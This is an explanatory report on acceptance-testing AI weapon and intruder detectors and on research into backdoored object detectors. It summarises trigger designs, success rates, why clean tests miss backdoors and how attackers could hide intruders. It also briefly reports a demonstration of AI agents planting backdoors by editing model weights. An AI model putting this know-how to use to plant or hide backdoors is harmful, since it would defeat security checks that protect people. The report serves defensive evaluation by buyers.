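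Testers should score the results by event. One event is one person carrying one weapon past the cameras, and it counts as detected if an alarm reaches the reviewer within the agreed time. Scoring by frame can hide serious failures. For example, ten people might each carry a gun through a corridor for 50 frames. One detector finds the gun in 40 frames of every walk, so it detects all ten people. Another finds it in every frame of eight walks and in no frame of the other two, so it misses two people. Both detectors have a recall of 80% by frame.

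The British government's i-LIDS programme tested video detection software from many suppliers and scored it by event. Systems had to detect defined "alarm events", such as someone abandoning a bag, according to the *i-LIDS brochure* from CAST, the government science centre that developed i-LIDS. Professional Security's *i-LIDS distributor* reports that CAST sold training and test footage to suppliers but kept back a final set for its own evaluations.

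Buyers should also withhold a test set from the supplier, who could otherwise tune the software to those scenes, perhaps without meaning to mislead anyone. The supplier can use some of the staged walks to configure the system, but the buyer should choose different routes, times, people and replicas for the final test and keep them secret. If the system fails and the supplier adjusts it, the next attempt needs new trials.

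Testers can also measure missing coverage separately from missed detections by picking spots at random from the floor plan, including spots that no camera covers. If cameras running the software cover 60% of the spots, and the detector finds 90% of the guns there, the system detects only 54% of guns overall. A supplier will naturally quote the 90%, but the school needs both numbers.

### How many trials are enough?

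If a detector's true miss rate is m and the trials are independent, the chance that it detects every weapon in n trials is (1 − m)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%, a tester needs enough trials that a detector with a miss rate of exactly 1% would have at most a 5% chance of detecting every weapon. This takes 299 trials without a miss, since 0.99²⁹⁸ is 5.004% and 0.99²⁹⁹ is 4.95%.

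A test can allow some misses if it includes more trials. This table gives the number needed for 95% confidence:

| Misses in the test | To show a miss rate below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 trials | 59 trials | 299 trials |
| 1 | 46 trials | 93 trials | 473 trials |
| 2 | 61 trials | 124 trials | 628 trials |

The buyer has to choose a row before the test begins. Otherwise a supplier whose detector fails at 299 trials can ask to continue to 473, then 628, and each extra chance makes a poor detector more likely to pass.

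At two minutes each, 299 trials take about ten hours, a small effort for a contract worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. But the standard is very demanding. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a miss, and one with a miss rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance.

Current weapon detectors may be far below this level. Dumitru and Spînu's detector missed almost 10% of the weapons in its test images. A person walking past a camera gives a detector many chances, but a detector that misses a weapon in one frame is more likely to miss it in the next. For most schools, estimating the miss rate is probably more useful than demanding a perfect score. If a detector misses 30 guns in 300 trials, its true miss rate is likely to be between about 7% and 14%, and a school can decide whether a detector with that miss rate is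 worth the money.

The trials also have to represent the conditions in which the system will work. If one person carries the same replica past the same camera 299 times at noon, the results are good evidence about that camera at noon but almost none about the car park at night. Spreading the trials across ten conditions is much better, but it leaves only about 30 for each, and 30 trials without a miss show only that the miss rate in that condition is below about 10%. If a particular place or time matters most, such as the main entrance before school, it should have its own target miss rate and enough trials to check it.

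### Published standards

Until recently, a buyer in Britain could look for a product that had passed a government evaluation programme. The programme, which grew out of i-LIDS, has closed. According to BRE Group's *CPNI Video Analytics Scheme*, consultation on a replacement would last until April 2025.

There is now an international standard. IEC's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2026), numbered IEC 62676-6, sets out how to test and grade software that analyses live video. It covers ten kinds of test:

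- moving objects
- unattended objects
- removed objects
- line crossing
- intrusion
- movement in the wrong direction
- loitering
- counting
- crowd density
- object classification

The standard also defines degrees of difficulty, which include night, poor light, camera shake and partly hidden targets. This should make it much harder for a supplier to present results from an empty car park on a clear day as if they applied everywhere. European countries have until 30 April 2027 to publish the standard nationally, according to the Slovenian edition, SIST's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2026).

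The standard is a good starting point for perimeter and city systems, because its ten tests cover their main tasks. It is less helpful for schools, because none of the tests is specifically for weapons, though a school could still use the standard's degrees of difficulty when planning staged trials. Buyers should also ask who carried out any test that a supplier mentions. The IEC doesn't certify products itself, so a claim to meet the standard is only as reliable as the test laboratory's report.

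### Testing again after changes

Like calibration, an acceptance test needs repeating after a software update or a camera change. It also needs repeating after building work or new lighting, and each season if the system operates outdoors. The retest can be shorter than the original. If an update has raised the miss rate to 10%, 29 trials have a 95% chance of producing at least one miss. They would probably not reveal a rise from 1% to 3%, so it is worth adding up the year's results to look for a gradual decline.

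Testers should keep the video from every staged trial. They can run each new version of the software on the recordings overnight, before it goes live, to see whether it misses anything the previous version detected. They shouldn't share the recordings with the supplier, who may add them to the training data. Even a perfect score wouldn't rule out a backdoor, since its trigger may not appear in any of the trials.

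## What a backdoor does to an object detector

When the trigger comes into view, a backdoored detector makes a mistake the attacker has chosen. It might stop detecting a person, for example, or label a rifle as an umbrella. Otherwise, it works much like a detector without a backdoor.

### One network, two rules

A network learns from the labels on its training images, whether or not those labels are correct. An attacker who corrupts some of the examples, or runs the training, can teach the network an exception along with its ordinary task. For example, the network might learn to recognize pistols except when the trigger is present.

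*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), an early paper on these attacks, explains the idea by imagining two networks. One does the ordinary task and the other looks only for the trigger, and a final step replaces the ordinary answer whenever the trigger appears. Anyone who examined such a model would notice the extra network. But a single network of standard design can do both jobs if its weights have the right values, so a backdoored model can have the same layers, file size and speed as a clean one.

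In a traffic-sign detector, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was in the image. They did this by comparing images with and without the trigger, which a buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

A clean test, which uses only images without the trigger, never activates the backdoor, however many images it includes. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion after a multi-year programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. They write in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that backdoors "remain dormant during normal testing".

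The programme also found that networks can acquire similar weaknesses without any attacker. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans". A network that has nearly always seen cows on grass may come to rely on the grass, and somebody who discovers this shortcut can exploit it much like a planted trigger. The false gun alarms that people in Cannes set off by stretching out an arm may have had a similar cause, though nobody has shown this. If a buyer finds that some odd object reliably makes a detector fail, that alone doesn't prove sabotage.

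### The traffic-sign experiment

Gu and colleagues tested the idea on Faster R-CNN, using 8,612 images of American traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They produced three backdoored detectors, each with a different trigger meant to make it classify stop signs as speed-limit signs.

The detector without a backdoor was 90.0% accurate on clean images, and the backdoored detectors were between 87.1% and 90.2% accurate. When the trigger was present, the backdoored detectors classified 90% to 94% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. One of them was only 0.7 percentage points less accurate on clean images than the detector without a backdoor, a difference that most buyers would ignore.

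In the detector that averaged 87.1%, accuracy on speed-limit signs changed more than the average, dropping from 88.3% to 76.3%. A buyer who compared each class with a version of the model without the backdoor would have had reason to investigate. Most buyers don't have such a version, and ordinary training can also make one class worse.

As a control, the researchers added a trigger to images and gave them to the detector without a backdoor. Its accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%, so the trigger caused some errors just by altering the picture. A backdoored detector trained to give triggered signs any wrong label was right only 1.3% of the time. The gap between 82.0% and 1.3% is much better evidence of a backdoor than the 1.3% alone.

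Nearly all of these tests used digitally altered images. The only physical check was a photograph of one stop sign near the researchers' office, which the backdoored detector labelled as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph is enough to show that a physical trigger can work, but not to estimate how often it does.

The backdoor also partly survived further training. After the detector was retrained on clean images of Swedish signs, the trigger still lowered its accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%. For a detector retrained from a model without the backdoor, the trigger lowered accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.2%. This matters because most security users start from weights that someone else trained.

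### Mislabelled, vanished and invented objects

A detector returns a list of boxes, and a backdoor can alter that list in several ways, whereas a backdoor in an image classifier can change only the one answer it gives for the whole picture. In *BadDet*, Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) planted backdoors with four different effects in Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, an early YOLO model. They trained and tested the detectors on everyday photographs from two standard collections, COCO and PASCAL VOC, and added the triggers digitally.

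**Mislabelled objects.** The detector gives an object the attacker's chosen label instead of the correct one. *ODPure* (2026), a paper on removing backdoors, points out that the box stays accurate, so the wrong label would be the only sign an operator could see. In tests by Chan and colleagues, 59% to 88% of objects with the trigger received the false label.

The consequence for security depends on which way the detector errs. If a scanner's software labels a knife as a pen, it raises no alarm and the bag goes through. Chan and colleagues give the example of a security system that mistakes a hostile car for a person authorised to enter. Labelling a harmless object as a weapon produces a false alarm, with a picture that a reviewer can check. In military target finding, the same kind of error could put a civilian lorry on a list of launchers.

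**Vanished objects.** A backdoor can make a detector return no usable box for an object that is plainly in view. The trigger made 55% to 80% of the objects vanish. Their average confidence scores were below 0.22, and over 80% of them scored below 0.15, so lowering the alarm threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 would have recovered few of them. Objects of the same class without the trigger averaged more than 0.75. Detectors without the backdoor missed fewer than 5% of the same objects, so the trigger wasn't simply covering them up.

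This is the worst of the effects for a guard, because an intruder can cross a fence without raising an alarm. As with any missed detection, there is no detection for the tracking software to follow or for reviewers to check.

**Invented objects.** The detector reports something that isn't there. This was the easiest effect to achieve, with success rates of 95% to 98%, and the false boxes had average scores above 0.95. An attacker could trigger false alarms whenever they chose, perhaps to draw guards to the wrong side of a site. A reviewer who looks at the frame will see an empty box and should cancel the alarm. But if one camera keeps producing these alarms, staff may stop trusting it or raise its threshold.

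Some backdoors affect every object in the image. In the BadDet tests, a single trigger made the detector give the false label to 47% to 76% of the other objects in the picture. Wang and colleagues describe more recent backdoors that can make a detector miss objects, mislabel them and report objects that aren't there, throughout the scene at once.

If a backdoor makes the detector produce hundreds of spurious boxes, somebody will notice quickly, but the false alarms may overwhelm the control room, as ordinary ones did in Cannes. If it instead makes the detector stop reporting anything, the output looks like that from a camera in a quiet corridor. Someone watching the live picture would see people without boxes around them, but often nobody is watching.

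### Why early success rates were too high

The attack success rate is the share of trials with the trigger present in which the backdoor has its intended effect. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, give essentially this definition for detectors, with a missed detection as one example. Deciding what counts as the intended effect is difficult. Chan and colleagues, for instance, counted an object as vanished even if its score only dropped from just above 0.5 to just below it, although a site with an alarm threshold of 0.3 would still have received an alarm.

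In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) retested several earlier attacks and found that they often worked less well than their published results suggested. They also developed a stronger attack, BadDet+, which makes a detector miss objects or mislabel them. The study helps buyers mainly by showing how to interpret claims about backdoors, including claims that a defence has stopped one.

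One problem was duplicate boxes. A detector can return two boxes for the same object with different labels, and non-maximum suppression usually keeps both, because it removes overlapping boxes only within a class. Earlier tests of mislabelling checked whether the false label had appeared, without checking whether the true one had gone. Dunnett and colleagues measured both on COCO:

| Detector | BadDet: false label appeared | BadDet: true label still detected | BadDet+: false label appeared | BadDet+: true label still detected |
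|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 99% | 76% | 99% | 3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 99% | 45% | 99% | 3% |
| DINO | 99% | 58% | 97% | 2% |

By the old measure, the BadDet attack succeeded 99% of the time on FCOS, a one-stage detector. But that measure counted an attack as successful even if the detector still found the true object, which happened in 76% of the trials. The false label therefore replaced the true one in at most 24% of them.

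Whether this difference matters depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker trying to hide a pistol fails if the detector labels it both "telephone" and "handgun" and the handgun box is still above the alarm threshold, because the alarm goes off. If the attacker wants a telephone to set off a gun alarm, an extra "handgun" box is enough, and the old measure is correct.

Another problem was that some researchers used mAP to measure disappearance. They put a trigger on every object in a test set, saw mAP collapse, and concluded that the objects had vanished. But mAP also falls when a detector draws duplicate boxes, confuses classes or places its boxes badly. Dunnett and colleagues retested an earlier attack called UBA on FCOS. With triggers present, mAP was only 4.9, yet just 29% of the objects had vanished. Many of the others presumably had boxes good enough to alert a guard, like the military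 vehicle that one detector boxed without its gun barrel.

A successful attack can also leave the same score almost unchanged. In one of the BadDet experiments on COCO, the detector missed 80% of the people with a trigger, and AP for the class "person" fell from 56.8 to 11.2. The overall mAP fell only from 36.9 to 36.1, because it averages over 80 classes. Anyone testing a security detector should ask for results on the class that matters, and count objects as well as average scores.

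Wang and colleagues still use mAP to decide whether their backdoors work, keeping only models that score above 0.6 on clean images and below 0.05 with the trigger. Using mAP this way is more defensible for attacks on a whole scene, where any kind of collapse counts as success. But it doesn't distinguish a detector that sends the control room many false detections from one that reports nothing, and staff would notice the false detections much sooner.

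Early tests also made attacks easier than they would be in practice, because they kept conditions constant. In real footage, objects change size as they move closer to the camera or further away. One earlier attack made Faster R-CNN miss 62% of objects when the trigger was always the same size in the image, but only 38% when the trigger's size varied with the object's.

### How well BadDet+ stays hidden

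BadDet+ performed well even by these stricter measures. On COCO, the mAP of FCOS on clean images fell only from 39.2 to 38.0, while the detector missed the triggered object in 97% of trials. For Faster R-CNN, mAP fell from 37.0 to 36.1, and the detector missed the object in 98% of trials. Each trial put a trigger on only one object, which is closer to a real intrusion than a scene full of triggers.

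DINO was a partial exception. The backdoor made objects vanish in 98% of trials here too, but clean mAP fell from 50.4 to 44.4. A buyer who expected the published score and ran the standard benchmark would see that something was wrong.

That buyer might still accept the model, because ordinary fine-tuning can cause drops in score just as large, as it did when Liezenga and colleagues trained RT-DETR on drone footage. A supplier could blame fine-tuning for a backdoored model's drop too, and fine-tuning usually is the cause of such drops. A buyer who tests only on their own images has even less evidence, because there may be no published score to compare with.

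A good score in a test on clean images is almost no evidence that a detector is free of backdoors, though a poor score can sometimes raise suspicion. The FCOS result is the clearest example, since a slightly different training run could easily cause a loss of 1.2 points.

### From digital images to real objects

In most of these experiments, software added the trigger to an image file. A security camera has to pick it up through a lens, from a distance and in whatever light there is. Dunnett and colleagues tested this step with traffic signs. They trained detectors on street images, added triggers digitally for one set of tests, and then used photographs of real signs with a physical trigger for another. The table shows how often the signs vanished:

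| Detector | BadDet+, digital | BadDet+, photographed | UBA, digital | UBA, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 94% | 60% | 62% | 15% |
| Faster R-CNN | 95% | 62% | 4% | 0.5% |
| DINO | 98% | 85% | 28% | 27% |
| YOLOv5 | 93% | 66% | 65% | 38% |

BadDet+ was between 13 and 34 percentage points less effective on photographs than on digital images. It remained a serious attack, but the digital figures clearly overstated its effect in front of a camera.

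UBA hardly worked on Faster R-CNN even digitally, where it reached only 4%, so its 0.5% in the street is weak evidence of a gap between the two settings. The FCOS results are better evidence, because UBA fell from 62% digitally to 15% in the street.

Mislabelling was also less reliable on photographed signs than in digital tests. BadDet+ produced the false label in 68% to 90% of trials on the photographed signs, but the detectors still found the true label in 19% to 44%, compared with no more than 8% in the digital tests. FCOS gave the false label to 85% of the photographed signs and the true label to 44%, so at least 29% had both.

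These rates are for single photographs, whereas a security camera gets many chances to detect someone. If a backdoor hides a person in 60% of frames and the frames are independent, it hides them in all five of five frames only 8% of the time. At 85%, it does so 44% of the time. Real frames aren't independent, so the true figures would be higher, but a backdoor with a high success rate per image may still fail against a system that needs to detect the person in only a few frames. A system that requires several detections in a row loses some of this advantage.

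Road signs are also a poor proxy for surveillance scenes. They are flat, rigid, brightly coloured and designed to be easy to see. People turn, bend and walk behind furniture, and a ceiling camera may show them only a few dozen pixels high. These conditions could make a trigger harder to recognise, although they also make people harder to find for a detector without a backdoor. The 60% to 85% for road signs therefore does not establish a success rate for a school corridor or a border tower.

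### Does the attacker need to control the training?

In the BadDet+ experiments, the attacker could tamper with the images and also controlled the training process. Dunnett and colleagues argue that this is realistic because many organisations pay outside firms to train models or start with weights from elsewhere. It still assumes a more powerful attacker than one who can only corrupt a few pictures in a public dataset.

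The BadDet+ paper found that poisoned data alone was unreliable. Adding more of it either failed to produce the intended behaviour or reduced accuracy on clean images so much that a tester would probably notice. One reason is that Faster R-CNN and FCOS learn to match several predictions to each object during training, which gives the true label more chances to survive. Poisoned data worked better at making DINO and YOLOv5 mislabel objects, and on YOLOv5 the older BadDet attack did better than BadDet+.

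Ordinary objects and clothing can also act as triggers, according to studies such as *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025). The researchers backdoored three one-stage detectors, YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and CenterNet, by poisoning only the training data. They filmed people indoors, in a corridor, outdoors and at the entrance to an underground car park, mostly within ten metres of the camera. In each of six kinds of scene, the detectors missed the person with the trigger in 90% to 100% of frames on average.

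The backdoor hardly changed accuracy on clean images. YOLOv3 scored 86.2 on mAP@0.5 without the backdoor and 86.1 with it, and the other two detectors improved slightly. In one clip where the trigger wasn't visible, the detectors found the person in more than 99% of frames, as expected when a backdoor is dormant.

Faster R-CNN was more resistant. Poisoned data alone didn't produce a satisfactory effect on it, but when the researchers also controlled the training, the attack's average success rate reached 94%. The two studies agree on this point.

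The difference between them probably comes from the task. Dunnett and colleagues wanted any kind of object to vanish, while Ma and colleagues needed only to hide people, which is an easier rule to learn and the one an intruder would want. Buyers, especially those who use a one-stage detector, shouldn't assume that an attacker needs access to the training process.

The video results have limits too. The main tests used about 11,400 frames from only 17 short clips, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Ma and colleagues report that distance and lighting mattered most, but the clips don't show what would happen with a ceiling camera 30 metres away in dim light. Counting missed frames also overstates the attack's effectiveness. In one six-second clip, YOLOv3 missed the person in 83% of frames. At 60 frames a second, it still detected them in about 60 frames, and an intruder alarm may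 need only a few to go off.

### Open-vocabulary detectors

*Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (Raj and Arora, 2026) describes itself as the first study of backdoors in detectors that are told in text which classes to find. Raj and Arora tested Grounding DINO and GLIP on six small, specialised datasets, including drone and thermal images.

In the paper's scenario, a customer with a few hundred labelled images pays an outside firm to adapt a public model. The firm leaves the model's main weights unchanged and trains a small addition that contains the backdoor, so comparing the main weights with the official release would show no difference.

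Grounding DINO gave the false label to 75% to 100% of triggered objects, and GLIP to 84% to 100%. The adapted models also outperformed the originals on clean images. On the thermal images, Grounding DINO's mAP rose from 54.2 to 78.2, while it gave 92% of triggered objects the false label. A customer would therefore see the improvement they paid for and have little reason to suspect a backdoor.

Adapting a model without a backdoor also improves its accuracy, so comparing the backdoored version with the original can hide any accuracy lost to the backdoor. On a dataset of vehicles, the original scored 61.5, the backdoored version 64.9 and a version adapted without a backdoor 66.8. The backdoor seems to have lowered the score by about two points, but the customer wouldn't know this without paying a second firm to adapt the original too.

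Raj and Arora also warn that a high disappearance rate does not prove that a backdoor works. One of the comparison methods made vehicles disappear in 100% of trials, yet AP for the target class was 78.6 both with and without the trigger. They explain that a model can get a perfect score by suppressing a class whether or not the trigger is present. They therefore require AP for the class to fall by at least half when the trigger appears. By that standard, their attack on Grounding DINO worked on five of the six datasets. It failed on the drone images, where AP fell only from 39.8 to 35.2.

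In open-vocabulary detectors, a backdoor can also depend on the wording of the query. The false label appeared 79% of the time with "bus", 71% with "buses" and only 4% with "a bus". An operator could avoid the backdoor by luck, and a tester who words the query differently from the operators could miss it. Raj and Arora expect that an attacker could overcome this dependence on wording, so rewording queries isn't a dependable protection.

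The main results come from digitally added triggers, and the study doesn't cover newer models such as SAM 3 or YOLOE-26. If filming physical triggers with a camera reduces the success of these attacks as much as it did for the attacks on road signs, their success rates in practice would be well below the published figures.

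## Why backdoors are considered more serious in security uses

A detector that counts sheep makes mistakes, but nobody plans around them. Security detectors have opponents, which is the main reason many people consider a backdoor graver in security than in most other uses. The full argument has six premises:

1. Someone gains when the detector fails.
2. That person can bring the trigger into view.
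3. The failure is silent.
4. Threats are too rare for operating records to reveal the backdoor.
5. One model may serve thousands of cameras.
6. The harm can be grave.

All six can hold for military and border systems. Several are weak for school cameras.

### Random misses and chosen misses

Suppose a baggage detector misses 5% of weapons at random. A smuggler has a one-in-20 chance of getting a pistol past it and can't tell in advance which bags it will miss. Now suppose the detector also has a backdoor that makes it miss 90% of weapons when the trigger is present. A smuggler who knows the trigger will probably succeed, while everyone else still faces the 5% miss rate.

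Testing would hardly show the difference. If one test image in 100,000 contains the trigger, the measured miss rate is

0.99999 × 5% + 0.00001 × 90% = 5.00085%

In a test on 100,000 images of weapons, the backdoor would add less than one miss to the usual 5,000, a number that typically varies by about 70 in either direction by chance. A tester who knew the normal miss rate exactly would still need almost two billion images to have a 50% chance of noticing the increase.

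The smuggler's prospects change much more:

| Outcome | Random misses only | Backdoor, with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| One check misses the weapon | 5% | 90% |
| Two checks with separate models both miss it | 0.25% | 4.5% |
| Two checks with the same model both miss it | 0.25% to 5% | 81% to 90% |
| One check misses it on five trips in a row | 0.00003% | 59% |

The second row applies if the two checks fail independently and only one of the models has the backdoor. In the third row, the 90% applies if the backdoor always works at both checks or at neither, and the 81% applies if it works or fails at each check independently.

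Two independent checks let through only one weapon in 400. If both use the same backdoored model, the second check adds almost no protection. If only the first model is backdoored, a smuggler has about the same chance of getting through as with one ordinary detector.

Real checks are less independent than the 0.25% implies, even without an attacker. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the think tank RAND, describes the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. She was walking a bicycle across the road, and two of the car's three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly. An unusual scene can make several checks fail at once, and a backdoor lets somebody cause this deliberately.

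### How well the premises hold

Smugglers, hostile states and enemy forces all gain from missed detections, and some have the money and patience to prepare for years. But *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) points out that attackers weigh the effort and expense of an attack against its benefits. This makes the first premise weak for schools. A teenager like the Antioch gunman may want to defeat a weapon detector but probably could not tamper with a supplier's model, and most organisations that could have little reason to attack a school.

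A central concern for IARPA, which ran the TrojAI programme, is that the attacker controls the trigger. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) explains that a trigger has to be rare where the model is used, or it would disrupt normal use and make people suspicious. It can also be something ordinary that is present only when the attacker wants it to be. In IARPA's example, a model distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing, and an attacker has trained it to treat anyone with a military patch as a civilian.

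People choose what they wear and pack, so an attacker can bring a backdoor's trigger into a security camera's view, but can't choose the camera's angle or distance. Zhang and colleagues studied a related problem by attaching printed patterns to a Jeep and filming it from a drone. The patterns were designed to confuse detectors that had no backdoor. They cut detection to nearly zero in digital tests, but in the field they stopped working when the drone was above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer make them out clearly. The researchers estimate that patterns would have to be at least as big as a football field to work at realistic military distances. A backdoored model may recognise its trigger more easily, since the attacker trained it to, but the camera still has to resolve the trigger. An attacker is therefore much more likely to succeed in showing a trigger to a baggage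 scanner or a doorway camera than to a satellite.

A backdoor that makes a detector miss an intruder sets off no alarm, so it is harder to notice than one that makes the detector report objects that are not there, which somebody may investigate. Backdoors are most dangerous where people look only at what the detector has marked, as is increasingly the case in large camera networks and military image analysis.

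A school is unlikely to discover a backdoor from its operating records. In the worked example of a district with 7,000 cameras, about 15 guns a year come into view and the detector misses 10% of them, or about 1.5 a year. Even if the district learned of every miss, one more caused by a backdoor wouldn't stand out, because three or more misses would occur by chance in nearly one year out of five.

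Airports and borders have far more real detections to study, but the chance of discovering a backdoor there depends mostly on how often the attacker uses the trigger. A spy who uses it once leaves almost no pattern, however many ordinary smugglers the system catches. A criminal group that uses it every week takes a bigger risk, because police may keep finding goods that passed through the same scanners.

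The number of cameras matters because most ordinary faults are local. A badly aimed camera misses things in one corridor, while a backdoored model creates the same weakness at every site that uses it. Reese and colleagues add that a backdoor doesn't have to work every time to be useful if the trigger will appear often. However, a burglar who wants to enter one warehouse gains nothing from the backdoor in the other 6,999 cameras. Wide use also gives more people a chance to notice something odd, and the supplier can replace the model everywhere with one update. Until the replacement is ready, every site has to decide whether to keep using a detector it can't trust.

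Many random misses by a gun detector do no harm, because nobody fires the gun. A miss caused by a backdoor is more likely to lead to harm, because whoever planted the backdoor probably intends to use it for something serious and can choose the worst moment. The harm from missing a particular gun is the same in either case. Reese and colleagues mention power cuts and battlefield deaths as possible results of backdoors in AI systems generally. These examples are hypothetical, and many security detectors guard things of modest value, such as building materials.

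### Driving and medical imaging

Researchers don't generally rank security above other uses. Abbasi and colleagues call backdoors a significant threat to detectors in driving, robot vision and video surveillance. Nguyen and colleagues, in a paper on attacks on sound models, also group self-driving cars with surveillance and safety inspection. The claim that backdoors are more serious in security uses rests on the six premises rather than on any measurement of harm.

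Backdoors may well be as dangerous in driving. A car that misreads a stop sign can kill someone within seconds, and thousands of cars may run the same model. But few people gain from a crash at a random junction, and crashes are investigated. Investigators reconstructed the last 5.6 seconds before the Uber collision and found that the software had changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times. A trigger left on a road sign would also affect every passing car that used the model, so a pattern of errors would soon appear. If an attacker wants to kill a particular passenger, most of these differences disappear, and the case for treating backdoors as serious is about as strong as it is in security.

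A missed tumour can go unnoticed, just as a missed intruder can, and one medical model may serve hundreds of hospitals. But the motive for planting a backdoor is usually weaker in medicine, because patients want a correct diagnosis. Fraud, such as justifying unnecessary treatment, is a more plausible motive, but a dishonest clinic could more easily falsify its own reports. An outsider would also have difficulty getting a trigger into a scan taken inside a hospital. Hospitals also eventually learn about many missed cancers, when the patients return with symptoms.

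### Who considers the risk serious

Government security agencies are the most worried about backdoors. Reese and colleagues say that a compromised model in a government or defence system is a national security concern. Their main reason is that developers rely on public data and other people's pretrained models, which no single organisation can fully check.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warned that poisoned data, hidden backdoors and malicious code can all compromise critical systems. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence* lists the agencies behind shared advice on the problem. They come from eight countries and include the US National Security Agency and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. New Zealand published the advice in March 2026.

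As early as 2019, Harvard's Belfer Center described attacks on AI as an emerging threat to national security. It argued that these attacks exploit limits in the algorithms that nobody could fix at the time, rather than mistakes in the code. It also pointed out that physical objects could now be used for cyberattacks.

These warnings are reasonable, but they are based on how an attack could happen, not on a record of attacks. DARPA, the US military's research agency, says the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". It notes that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in laboratories, with complete control over the data and access to the model's inner workings. Its SABER programme aims to create a team that can attack military AI systems under realistic conditions and measure what happens.

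### Has anyone done it?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a planted backdoor in a security detector in real use. Reese and colleagues report that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild", and that most publicly disclosed cases of model tampering are academic demonstrations or fairly simple attempts. When the programme applied its detection methods to models from public repositories, it found no coordinated attacks on widely deployed systems.

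This is real evidence against the more alarming claims, because TrojAI began work in 2020 and its teams knew what to look for. It is weaker evidence about security products, because most are closed-source and a search of public repositories wouldn't cover them. The methods can also miss backdoors in the models they do examine. Reese and colleagues warn against treating the result as a "guarantee of safety".

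Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, report that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, in early 2024. The files contained ordinary malware that could run when somebody loaded them, and similar files were still turning up a year later. Insiders may also tamper with models. Reese and colleagues cite a news report that an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had sabotaged the training of a model, though few details are public. Neither case involved a known hidden trigger, but both show that people can get harmful files or changes into places that developers trust.

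The backdoors reported in November 2026 were also demonstrations. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) and *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (The Hacker News, 2026) describe research on AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers, rather than on object detectors.

A third demonstration is closer to surveillance. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) reports that researchers at Purdue and Stony Brook universities had AI agents plant backdoors in five models that process both images and text. Each backdoor cost less than $30. If the same becomes possible for object detectors, many more people will be able to backdoor them. But an attacker would still have to get the backdoored model into the system they want to defeat.

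### How much access does an attacker need?

Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI about who could reach their data and models. Only 6.6% said outsiders could reach the training data, and only 4.7% said outsiders could reach both the training data and the inputs to the finished model. The researchers call this "a low attack surface towards backdoors". Many published attacks also assume more access than is realistic. In 20 of the 32 backdoor studies the researchers considered, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, but in practice outsiders rarely supplied a share in that range.

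The 4.7% is probably too low for security cameras. It counts only models that outsiders can submit inputs to, and anyone can submit an input to a street camera by walking past it, so the 6.6% is a fairer comparison. More importantly, 48.1% of respondents fine-tuned models from third parties, and an attacker who tampers with one of those models doesn't need access to the buyer's data. The survey covered many industries, so the shares may be quite different among camera suppliers.

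### Easier ways to get past a detector

Someone who wants to avoid detection has several options, and planting a backdoor is usually one of the more demanding:

| Route | Access needed | Reliability | Traceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding the object | None to the system | High against ordinary video; much lower against X-ray or metal detection | Little trace unless somebody searches the person or bag |
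| Altering the scene to deceive a sound model | None to the system, though knowledge of the model helps | Often poor when distance or angle changes | The altered object may be visible on the recording |
| Compromising the camera or network | The device, its network or its software | High while the access lasts | May leave computer logs or gaps in the video |
| Planting a backdoor | The data, training or weights, usually before installation | Uncertain; the strongest attack hid 60% to 85% of photographed road signs | No alarm, but saved copies of the model preserve the evidence |

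Zhang and colleagues conclude that other ways of hiding something are often cheaper, more practical and more effective than attacking the AI. For example, they found that an attack designed specifically for AI reduced a speech recognition system's accuracy at identifying speakers from 82% to 70%, while a simple change to the recordings reduced it to 32%. The study covers attacks on sound models, not backdoors, but an attacker choosing a method would make the same comparison.

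Video makes it even harder to hide from a detector. Zhang and colleagues calculate that even an attack that works 99% of the time would let the detector find a vehicle in one frame out of 100, or once every 3.3 seconds, which is often enough for good software to track it. This argument is much weaker for a system that needs several detections in a row, which might never raise an alarm at that rate.

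An attacker who compromises the camera or its network can interfere with the video or the alarms directly, which avoids the problem of reliability. Smith and Ingram of Sandia National Laboratories argue that ordinary cyberattacks on AI systems are often more practical than mathematical attacks on the model, provided the attacker can get into the system. Zhang and colleagues add that an intruder who can alter images inside a military network could also do more destructive things there.

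A backdoor is therefore most attractive where the simpler methods fail. It offers little to a school gunman, who can defeat the cameras by keeping the gun under a coat. It would be more useful to a smuggler facing an X-ray scanner, although at most airports an officer still looks at every image. If airports let software clear bags on its own, a backdoor would become much more useful. It would probably be most useful to a hostile state, which can prepare for years and faces analysts who have far too many images to check by eye.

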